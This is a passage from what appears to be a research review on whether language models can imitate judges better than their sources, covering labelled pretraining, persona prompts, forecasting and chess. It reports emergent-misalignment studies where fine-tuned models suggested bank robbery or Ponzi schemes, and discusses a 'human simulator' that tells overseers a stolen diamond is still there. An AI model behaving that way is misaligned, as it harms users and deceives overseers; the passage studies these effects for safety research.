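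The main test has four operators and seven agents. The model sees agents A, B and C use all four operators, but it never sees the other agents use the fourth. In one version of the world, the truthful agents form a group:

| Agent | Operators 1 to 3 | Operator 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | truthful | truthful |
| C | untruthful | untruthful |
| D | untruthful | never shown |
| E and F | mixed | never shown |
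| G | truthful | never shown |

The model had to predict what G would write with the fourth operator. G had so far behaved like A and B, who use the operator's true meaning, so the model gave the true answer for G. It gave the false answer for D, who resembles C. For E and F, who fit neither group, its predictions varied a lot between runs.

In the other version of the world, A, B and C are each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The model still sees the true meaning of every operator, but from different agents, and nothing connects those true statements to each other. The model predicted that G, the most truthful of the four new agents, would be untruthful about operator 4. The training agent most similar to G had agreed with G on two operators and was wrong about operator 4.

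Probes gave a similar result in worlds with 8 to 20 operators. Joshi and colleagues trained a probe on half the operators to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful, then tested it on the other half. The probe did better, and its results varied less, when the truthful agents formed a group.

Suppose one good judge in the training data is excellent at spotting forged paintings and another at spotting unsafe bridges, but otherwise they write like everyone else. The model can learn to imitate each of them on her own subject, but it can't learn what a good judge is like in general, so it can't tell whom to imitate on a new subject. If both of them show their measurements and admit their doubts, and bad judges usually don't, the model can group them together. But it will then also tend to believe a crank who does the same.

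Even the successful version of the experiment demonstrates selection, not extrapolation. The model answered correctly for G because it had already learned the true meaning of operator 4 from A and B. Joshi and colleagues point out that, if their hypothesis is right, a model couldn't generalize to a context where it had seen no truthful statements. Simulating an idealized overseer who recognizes a fake that no living person could recognize would require that kind of generalization.

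The experimenters also chose the true meanings at random, so the model could not identify them. It learned which agents agree with each other. If the most careful people all share a mistake, a model that learns this way will attribute that mistake to any careful speaker.

Real text differs from this world in ways that could help or hurt. Each line names its agent, while a language model has to infer who is speaking. The true and false answers are also equally easy to compute, and Joshi and colleagues leave open whether that holds for real questions, where the truth may be either simpler or more complicated than the myth. (They also looked at whether the model computes one answer or both before choosing, which bears on a later section.)

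### Labels on the training text

If good speakers don't have visible features in common, developers can add one to the training text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Before pre-training, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text. Segments that scored above a threshold got a marker meaning "good" in front of them, and the rest got one meaning "bad". The model could then learn from the bad text while also learning which text was bad. To use the model, the researchers gave it the "good" marker first and let it continue.

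When a model was pre-trained on labeled text, its output had an average offensiveness score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pre-training. It matched or slightly outperformed the ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage. Removing the bad text altogether also made output less offensive, but reduced general ability more than labeling did on two of the three tasks. Labeling from the start worked better than labeling late. On a measure of leaked personal information, the fully labeled model scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for one trained normally for the first half and with feedback for the second.

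The three scorers measured offensiveness, personal information and compliance with a style guide for Python code, not truth. Korbak and colleagues evaluated the models with the same scorers that had labeled the training text, so the models may partly have learned the scorers' errors. Models trained on labeled text did worse than ordinarily pre-trained models on tests of whether the programs they generated worked.

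A quality label differs from an expert prompt in what it selects. "You are an expert" shifts weight between speakers, but a label shifts weight between answers, whoever wrote them. By Bayes' rule,

p(answer | good, question) ∝ p(answer | question) × p(good | answer, question).

In the mixed crowd from the previous section, answers are right 61.5% of the time, and an expert prompt could raise that to 90% at most. Now suppose a fact-checker labels every answer, and correctly classifies 90% of both the true and the false ones. Among the answers she labels good, the share that are true is

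(0.615 × 0.9) / (0.615 × 0.9 + 0.385 × 0.1) = 93.5%.

A model that learned this relationship perfectly would be more accurate than the experts, because the checker supplies information that the speakers didn't have. The model would also have to predict her verdicts on new questions, which is harder than remembering her verdicts on old ones.

The result now depends on the checker. If the fake diamond fools her, she labels "the diamond is still there" good and "the diamond is gone" bad, and conditioning on her "good" label makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer. A model that conditions on human approval is a human simulator, and here it simulates the checker.

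### An address that means something

Labels can also identify where a text comes from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of pre-training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. Hubinger and colleagues had proposed such labels as a cue that is hard to fake, and this experiment is a small-scale test of how much the labels help.

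Gao and colleagues made up a web address for each of ten benchmarks, such as www.factquizmaster.com for one on elementary science facts, and put it before the questions. They gave the same prompts to two models that differed mainly in whether an address meant anything during training, and this comparison is the experiment's best feature. The models had 1.6 billion parameters, and the figures are average scores.

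| Pre-training | No address | Made-up address |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| With source labels | 56.7 | 57.2 |

Adding addresses to the prompt had almost no effect on the ordinary model and raised the labeled model's score by half a point. This supports the explanation that expert prompts do little partly because the expert phrase is weak evidence. But the gain is small even with reliable labels. Labeling the training text helped more, adding a full point without any address in the prompt. The labeled model did as well as an ordinary one trained on 50% more text.

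Without worked examples in the prompt, the choice of address mattered more. On a test of common-sense knowledge, the labeled model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a real trivia site (www.factmonster.com) and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. On a set of easy science questions, the three scores were 69.6%, 70.7% and 66.7%. Each task had 1,000 questions, so the six-point gain is probably not due to chance in which questions were chosen, but Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. A trivia site differs from 4chan in format as well as accuracy, so its address may have helped mainly by signaling that a quiz question was coming, as worked examples would have.

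Gao and colleagues also replaced every address with a random string, so that the label showed only which documents came from the same place. The average score without a label in the prompt was again 56.7, so grouping the documents was enough, as it was in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. But nobody could invent a useful new label for that model, because a new random string would carry no information the model could use. A made-up address like factquizmaster.com can work only because the model generalizes from the words in it. Using such an address is a very modest version of describing a source better than any in the data.

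Training with labels can have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to compare models trained with and without labels. The labeled models were worse at inferring the hidden properties of the text from short prompts, and caught up only with longer ones. If the source is usually given in training, a model has less need to learn how to infer it, which is a disadvantage when the label is missing or false.

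### A narrow lesson in bad behavior

Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that examples from one subject can change how a model behaves on others. The most dramatic cases involve bad behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming tasks with insecure code, and the models began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the rate of such answers in their study as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

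As a control, they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad effect largely disappeared. The code was the same, but a different kind of person would write it in that context. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code didn't produce the effect either.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, extended this from code to advice. The researchers had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one field made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. After training on wrong car advice, for example, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training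 on the correct answers had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and gets a score for each. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini became malicious when the scores rewarded bad advice. A score carries far less information than a written example, so they suspect the training drew on a character the model could already represent. o3-mini sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

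The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features that people can try to interpret, to look for such a character inside GPT-4o. They identified ten features, out of about 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled the misbehavior. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misbehaving versions behave better.

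Malicious advice and factual errors were partly separate. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often, but it did not make more factual errors. A feature connected with satire did produce factual errors. This counts against morals and accuracy moving together on a single scale from bad speakers to good ones, so a model could become nicer without becoming a better judge.

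OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, looked at the features that training on bad advice had weakened. The most weakened one is normally active at the start of an assistant's reply and in text that explains things in a practical tone. Restoring it brought malicious answers below 1% in all the misbehaving models. Suppressing features of this kind in the original GPT-4o often had little effect, so having them seems to prevent misbehavior more than lacking them causes it.

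Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, are a simpler tool for the same job. According to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*, the researchers compare a model's activations when it shows a trait, such as flattery or making things up, with its activations when it doesn't. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it).

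Adding a multiple of v while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can use the same vector to monitor whether fine-tuning has shifted a model's character. Of these vectors, the one for making things up is the most closely related to accuracy. Subtracting it might stop a model from inventing an answer, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

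### Is it really a character?

Researchers disagree about whether any of this involves a change of persona. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalization from similar examples. They found that the fine-tuned model tended to give more malicious answers to test questions that were closer to the harmful training data in the base model's representation. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found no general direction for misbehavior that transferred between models, and they conclude that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well-behaved its answer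 would be afterward.

The best opposing evidence comes from experiments that intervene on the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of activation directions, present before fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of harmful data share. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut broad misbehavior from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without the harmful training produced misbehavior in up to 45.4% of answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) induced or reversed the effect using features they found in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

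Interventions are better evidence of a cause than correlations with distance, so a learned character probably plays some part. But Li and colleagues' result means that this character doesn't appear equally on every question. A model trained to be a careful judge may therefore be less careful on questions unlike its training examples, where people most need it to be careful.

### The same method in the good direction

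GPT-4o didn't misbehave after training on good advice, but it hadn't misbehaved before either, so that control couldn't show an improvement. Wang and colleagues instead retrained a model that had started giving malicious answers after training on insecure code. Only 120 examples of secure code reduced its malicious answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so retraining in a different field repaired the model's character better than its coding.

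Those experiments restored a character that GPT-4o already had. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral 7B that would help with almost anything and responded unsafely to harmful requests more than 90% of the time. They wrote four constitutions, or lists of principles, based respectively on consequentialism, Kantian duty, Aristotelian virtue, and the idea that an AI should be subordinate to humans. A larger model revised Mistral's answers to harmful requests so that they followed one of these constitutions. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral on 500 revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

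In the narrow version, all 500 revised answers concerned a single kind of request, either harassment or illegal acts. The training still made Mistral much safer, including on kinds of harm excluded from the training data. Even the least successful narrow model gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than before training.

A model could achieve this by learning to refuse anything that sounds bad, without changing its character. So Del Pinal and colleagues also asked each model whether it agreed with 360 statements about ethics, such as the claim that people should follow moral rules regardless of the consequences. They scored each model from 2 to 8 on how strongly it favored the philosophy it had been trained on, compared with the other three philosophies and the other three models. Random rankings would average 5. After narrow training, the virtue and duty models scored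 8, the consequentialist model 7 and the subordinate model 5.

These scores suggest that the first three models learned more than how to refuse, although the virtue result is less informative because Mistral already agreed with virtue ethics. The subordinate model's weak result may support a suspicion of Del Pinal and colleagues that a perspective not well represented in the pre-training text will generalize less predictably, even if it is a good one and does well on familiar cases. If they are right, training a model to answer as an idealized overseer would generalize less predictably than training it on any of these philosophies, all of which people have written about for centuries. The evidence is thin, however, because there are only four constitutions, and Del Pinal and colleagues attribute the even lower score of the broadly trained subordinate model mainly to hedged answers.

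Good behavior learned in pre-training may not survive later fine-tuning either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested models whose pre-training text included extra material about well-behaved AI. These models behaved better by default, but harmful fine-tuning still corrupted them.

### Honest about the same beliefs

Honesty, like safety, is different from accuracy, because an honest speaker says what she believes whether or not she is right. The MASK benchmark, described in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), tests honesty separately from accuracy. It first elicits what a model believes, then pressures the model to lie and checks whether it contradicts that belief. A model that mistakenly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and still says so under pressure, counts as honest.

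*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3 14B with the help of a probe that monitors its activations raised its honesty score on MASK, while its scores on MMLU and grade-school mathematics stayed close to the original model's. Those scores were stable partly because the researchers chose the final model only from versions that kept at least 95% of the original performance, but this rule would not have hidden a large gain in accuracy.

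Activation steering can also restore a model's honesty without fully restoring its good behavior in general. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on reckless financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its MASK honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original model raised honesty to 79.4%, well above its original level. But 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned, many more than would be expected if the vector had simply restored the original assistant.

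It is also unclear how much honesty training depends on examples of honesty. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3 32B on several datasets of honest answers and, as a control, on ordinary instructions from Alpaca's training set. Training on the control data also produced high honesty scores. The researchers suggest that standard chat training may encourage honesty, in which case an "honest speaker" may be little more than the usual assistant.

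Honesty can also mean admitting ignorance, which may conflict with task performance. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) studies models that became worse at recognizing unanswerable questions after fine-tuning on a specific task. With existing methods for restoring this ability, the more of it a model recovered, the worse it did on the task. The paper's method achieved a better balance, so the conflict is at least partly avoidable.

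Even a perfect MASK score would be very weak evidence that a model truthfully reports whether the diamond is still in the vault. In MASK, a model's beliefs are inferred from its answers when it isn't under pressure. A human simulator would say that the diamond is still there with or without pressure, so it would be scored as completely honest.

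## Do expert personas make models better at judging other people's work?

An overseer mostly judges other people's work, by grading answers, looking for flaws in arguments and deciding whether plans are safe to approve. Tests of expert personas on exam questions, such as those by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, don't measure this skill. A biologist persona that doesn't add to a model's knowledge of biology could still make the model notice a missing control group more readily, penalize it more heavily, or give a less certain verdict.

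Not all of these changes would make it a better judge. Suppose, roughly, that

grade = sensitivity × quality + leniency + noise.

If a persona only lowers leniency, every grade drops by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. To separate good work from bad more reliably, the persona has to raise sensitivity or reduce noise. Leniency is still a real problem. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), a study of merchant risk assessment, five model judges scored on average 0.46 points above the consensus of 26 payment-industry experts. But if that gap were the same for every item, subtracting 0.46 from each score would remove it without a persona.

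The most direct experiment would compare human experts' grades with the grades one model gives the same work with and without an expert persona. Searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no controlled test of this kind, so the evidence is thin. The closest test is from 2023 and used panels of judges.

### Panels of referees

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used 80 open-ended questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a smaller model, Vicuna-13B. Three people judged each pair, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The researchers got verdicts either from a single model or from two copies of it that took turns discussing the answers for two rounds. The copies were given either the same role ("You are now an Annotator") or different roles.

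Besides plain agreement, they report kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one judge, no role | 53.8% | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5, two judges, same role | 53.8% | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5, two judges, different roles | 60.0% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, one judge, no role | 61.3% | 0.36 |
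| GPT-4, two judges, different roles | 63.8% | 0.40 |
| One human annotator (average of three) | 71.7% | 0.54 |

The human figure is flattering, because each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority.

Adding a second GPT-3.5 judge made no difference to agreement when both had the same role, and raised it by six points when the roles differed. Six points is only five of the 80 questions, so even if the varied panel corrected five of the single judge's verdicts and made none worse, an exact test would give p = 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. GPT-4 gained two questions, and Chan and colleagues didn't report an identical-role panel for it. Other settings mattered about as much as the roles. Three GPT-3.5 judges with different roles agreed with the majority 60% of the time when they took turns and 55% when they spoke simultaneously. Chan and colleagues also report 62.5% for what looks like the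 same turn-taking set-up.

If the gain is real, expertise may not be the cause. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so two copies with the same role should give nearly the same judgments, and the second adds almost nothing. Different roles make the judgments differ, which can help even if neither role improves a judge (the next section explains why averaging several judges helps). Personas that differed in something unrelated to expertise, such as favorite color, might have worked as well.

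The roles weren't experts on the questions either. Chan and colleagues modeled them on earlier work about judging summaries and used General Public, Critic, News Author, Psychologist and Scientist. The General Public prompt describes someone who wants updates on "the investigation", which has little to do with comparing advice about stress. The Critic prompt includes instructions to question the other judges and to offer an alternative when two answers seem equally good. Those instructions could help even without the word "critic".

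On a second task, rating replies in 60 conversations, using a panel instead of a single judge raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.544 to 0.552 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.658 to 0.684 for GPT-4, averaged over four qualities. The GPT-4 panel did better on three of the qualities but worse at judging whether replies were grounded in the supplied facts, where the correlation fell from 0.774 to 0.722. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of model judges, reports that ChatEval improved on prompting a single model by roughly 10 to 16%, but in the original paper those figures compare the panel with G-EVAL, a different grading method. Compared with Chan and colleagues' own single GPT-4 judge, the gain is only 3 to 4%.

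The same survey describes DEBATE, a system in which one model scores a text and another attacks the score, for instance because the scorer was too lenient about factual errors. It outperformed earlier single-judge methods on summaries and dialogue, but the gain could come from the critic's role or from looking at the work twice. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that models debating in a group can give worse answers than one model working alone, particularly when a weak model joins a strong one. Chan and colleagues also found that agreement declined with a fifth role and didn't clearly improve with more rounds of discussion.

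### Predicting one person's ratings

If a persona is going to summon a better judge, a description of a judge has to tell the model something about her verdicts. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much such descriptions reveal. They took ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony, and for each one they fitted a regression of the form

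rating = effect of the annotator's traits + effect of the text + remainder.

The traits included age, gender and, in some datasets, attitudes and habits. They explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings. In the dataset where they explained the most, the text explained another 24%, and 65% remained unexplained. For comparison, similar traits explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

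Traits that explain 72% of the variance nearly halve the typical (root-mean-square) error of a prediction, but traits that explain 10% reduce it by only about 5%, since √0.9 is about 0.95. So even a model that used the description as well as the regression does would predict a particular person's rating of a rude tweet only slightly better than it would without the description.

Hu and Collier then asked six models to predict 600 individual ratings from each of four datasets, with and without a description of the annotator. GPT-4 predicted irony ratings somewhat better with the description. But the share of variance that its predictions explained fell from 0.56 to 0.53 on one set of toxicity ratings and from 0.16 to 0.12 on another. On average across the six models, the description modestly improved some measures and did not improve others.

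The largest gain came from a base model. On the first set of toxicity ratings, Llama 2 70B rose from 0.17 to 0.40 with the description, while its chat version rose only from 0.39 to 0.42. This looks like what we'd expect if assistant training had already selected a good speaker. But most of the base model's gain can't have come from information about the annotator, because the annotators' traits explained only 3% of the variance in those ratings. More likely, the extra text made it clearer what kind of answer to give. A good control would be a description of the wrong annotator, which might have helped just as much.

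Persona descriptions helped most where annotators often disagreed, but only slightly, as with ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. They could move a prediction from 3 to 4, but seldom from 0 to 4. In a separate test on 21 survey questions, the best model captured about 81% of what a regression trained on the real answers could explain. The models did well on questions where traits predict answers well, such as how people voted. Where traits explained less than 10% of the variance, the models' predictions often explained none of it.

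"A careful and knowledgeable judge" also describes a group, and it leaves many of an individual judge's verdicts undetermined. Hu and Collier didn't test questions with a right answer, where expertise may be more informative than age or gender. But their results make it unlikely that a short description is enough to reproduce one person's judgment of ordinary texts.

Spelling out a person's criteria works much better than assigning a persona. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) gave Qwen2.5 32B a rubric of what a particular user wanted from an answer. The model preferred the same answer as human raters in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. These were easy pairs, since the human raters gave the better answers an average of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worse ones 0.12. With a rubric, the model also doesn't have to work out what to look for, as it does with a persona, but whoever writes the rubric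 must already know.

### When the better judge agrees less

All of these studies score a judge by how closely it matches people. This can reward the wrong judge. Suppose that every piece of work is either sound or flawed, and that human experts classify 85% of it correctly. Judge A is right 95% of the time, and her mistakes have nothing to do with theirs. She agrees with the experts when both are right or both are wrong:

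0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5%.

Judge B has no view of the work but predicts the experts' verdict correctly 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. B agrees with them more often than A does, yet B is correct in only

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% of cases.

An expert persona that raises agreement with experts might be improving the model's judgment or only its imitation of experts. To tell which, experimenters need cases where they know the experts were wrong, such as reports with a planted flaw that most reviewers miss. The persona should help the model find the flaw if it improves judgment, but make the model miss it too if it only improves imitation. Chan and colleagues' test can't distinguish the two because its only standard was the annotators' majority verdict.

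A model can also appear to outdo human experts just because it has an easier target. In *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026), two specialists rated insights that an AI system had drawn from simulations, and their ratings correlated at 0.807. Model judges matched the *average* of the two specialists more closely than the specialists matched each other. The paper rightly calls this a statistical artifact. Averaging removes some of each rater's noise, so if r is the correlation between two equally good experts with independent errors, a third expert no better than they are would correlate with their average at

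r / √((1 + r) / 2) = 0.807 / √0.9035 ≈ 0.85.

A model that scores 0.85 against the average would therefore be only as good as one more specialist, even though 0.85 is higher than 0.807.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats agreement among humans as the practical ceiling for a model judge on subjective rubrics. That is reasonable if the goal is a cheap substitute for human raters, but the measure can't identify a judge that is better than the raters, because a judge that noticed something they all missed would lose points.

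Many questions have no agreed answer for the experts to miss. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a model judge and human annotators scored the same 100 pairs of answers on several qualities. They agreed closely on how well an answer fitted its assigned persona, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, perhaps because the persona gave them something definite to check against. They agreed only weakly on subjective matters such as whether the register was appropriate, and the humans agreed only weakly with each other on those too. (The personas belonged to the models that wrote the answers, not to the judge.)

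ChatEval contains an example of such a case. Two answers to a question about dealing with stress give nearly the same advice, one briefly and one in more detail. One referee preferred the detail, another pointed out that a stressed reader may want something short, and the panel settled on a tie, which was also the human verdict. Neither referee had made a mistake that expertise would correct. The choice of persona here determines whose standards apply, so replacing a member of the public with a critic replaces one taste with another. Anyone who wants a better judge for such a question first has to say what would make a judge better, such as being more consistent or noticing things that the other judges accept as important once they are pointed out.

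### Superforecasters

Forecasting avoids much of this, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. A model also can't have memorized an outcome that came after its training data ended. Superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts, are a real group of better judges, and people have written a lot about how they work. So if a persona can improve a model's judgment at all, it should be able to do so in forecasting.

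The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't):

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)².

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For comparison, *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites 2024 results from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, in which the general public scored 0.121 and superforecasters scored 0.096, a gap of about 0.025.

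Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested prompts on 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, such as whether X would declare bankruptcy that year. Their plain prompt asked only for a probability. The first study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and the second added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. The table gives estimates for some of the prompts from the preregistered analysis. A negative number means better forecasts than with the plain prompt.

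| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Short superforecaster persona | −0.001 | no |
| Long superforecaster persona | −0.002 | no |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | no |
| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 | no |
| Think in terms of frequencies | −0.014 | no |
| Procedure written by superforecasters | +0.023 | yes, worse |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | yes, worse |

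The best estimate of the short persona's effect is almost exactly zero, but the experiment wasn't large enough to rule out a useful one. The standard error was about 0.0055, so the 95% interval was roughly −0.012 to +0.010. A true gain of 0.012 would be about half the gap between the public and the superforecasters.

The short persona did make the forecasts more extreme. They were on average 17.1 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt. More extreme forecasts improve a forecaster's score only if she is right often enough. For example, raising a forecast from 63.4% to 67.1% improves the expected score only if the outcome happens more than 65.25% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The persona made the models sound more confident, as a superforecaster with good reasons might, but it didn't make them measurably more accurate.

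The instructions about base rates and frequencies, which describe what good forecasters do rather than who they are, look more promising. A simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and between models found a significant benefit from both. The second study combined such instructions, but no combination reliably improved forecasts. It reused the same 100 questions, so any improvement would have needed confirmation on new ones.

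Naming a careful method doesn't guarantee that a model carries it out well, as the two harmful prompts suggest. The superforecasters' procedure had the model give odds, think of two or three related statements, revise the odds on the assumption that each was true, and then settle on a final figure. The Bayesian prompt asked it to begin with a prior probability and update it. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models superficially imitated Bayesian updating without doing the underlying calculation properly. (In the simpler analysis, the harm from the superforecasters' procedure was no longer significant after correction for the number of prompts.)

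Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models questions from the forecasting site Metaculus along with summaries of relevant news. One prompt told the model that it was a superforecaster and asked for a probability. Another asked for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the question. On the main set of 334 questions, 11 of the 12 models were less accurate with the script than with the direct prompt. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3, where lower is better, rose from 0.135 to 0.199. On a second set of 130 questions, it rose from 0.138 to 0.154, a difference that could be due to chance.

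Both prompts invoke an expert, so this doesn't show whether a persona works better than a plain question. But it does fit the worry that a model may treat a description of an impressive author as the start of a story. Lu had to insist in the prompt that the two forecasters are never wrong, because otherwise the script sometimes had them sighing over a failed prediction. A model writing such a plausible scene has no particular reason to make a character's forecast match its own best estimate.

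Lu also concludes that human experts remained far ahead of the models, but compares the experts' *median* score across questions, 0.0225, with the models' average scores. The experts' average was 0.157, no better than o3's, although they answered fewer than half of the questions. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much room a superforecaster persona had to improve o3.

Training has improved forecasts more than prompting with a forecaster persona did. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 improved its Brier score from 0.221 to 0.200. A control model that received the same training with randomized labels reached 0.214, so about two thirds of the gain depended on correct labels. That portion, 0.014, is many times Schoenegger and colleagues' estimate for either persona, though the models and questions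 differ. The training rewarded forecasts that came closer to what happened, regardless of what a human judge would have thought of them. It therefore needs outcomes that somebody eventually observes, which excludes questions such as what is inside a vault that stays closed.

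## Can a model outperform the people it learned from?

Tests of judgment rarely show whether a model has become better than the people it learned from, because those people usually also set the standard it is judged by. Chess avoids this problem because players' ratings are based on the results of their games. Experimenters can also exclude strong players' games from the training data and then measure how well the model plays.

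Ratings also make the size of an improvement easy to interpret. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above her opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 500 gives 0.95. The chess site Lichess uses a related system, Glicko-2.

### Models that saw only weak players

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on chess games people played on Lichess in 2023. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

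Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. At either rating, that model would score over 90% against the best player in its training games. Zhang and colleagues also had to estimate Stockfish's ratings, but the uncertainty was only about 45 to 60 points, far too little to explain a gap of 450.

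The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. The other two did so only at low temperatures.

### Why a vote can beat the best voter

As Zhang and colleagues' first proposition states, a perfect copy of k people who are equally likely to answer each question earns only their average score, so it can't transcend the best of them:

R(copy) = (1/k) × Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ).

Lowering the temperature can break this limit. Suppose a position has one good move, and Ann and Ben each play it 40% of the time. Otherwise, Ann attacks too early and Ben retreats for no reason. A model that copies both perfectly plays the good move 40% of the time, attacks 30% of the time and retreats 30% of the time, so it is no better than either of them. At a lower temperature, it plays the good move more often, because that is already its most likely move.

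A temperature τ usually works by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescaling, so that they again add up to 1:

p_τ(move) = p(move)^(1/τ) / Σ p(m)^(1/τ), summed over all moves m.

Ann and Ben each choose wrongly more often than not, but their mistakes differ, so the good move has the most votes. The model plays that move 47% of the time at τ = 0.5, 90% at τ = 0.1, and almost 100% near zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model at a low enough temperature outperforms its best source if and only if it would do so by always choosing the most probable answer.

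They also prove that this works in two simple cases. In the first, a single player knows the best move but sometimes moves at random. The random moves are spread over many alternatives, so the best move remains the most probable, and the model can play better than the player it learned from. In the second, each specialist in a group answers correctly on their own subject and guesses at random on every other. The guesses favor no particular answer, so the vote of the one specialist who knows the subject puts the correct answer ahead.

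The same thing happens with judges who have to say yes or no. If five judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 68.3%.

With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that all five judges believe a certain kind of fake diamond is real. When they see one, all five give the wrong answer, so the vote is wrong too, and adding a thousand judges with the same belief changes nothing. A vote can also be right less often than a single judge. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five is right 31.7% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2% of the time. A model that copied these judges would give the right answer in 40% of its samples at normal temperature, but almost never near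 zero temperature.

### Which mistakes cancel out

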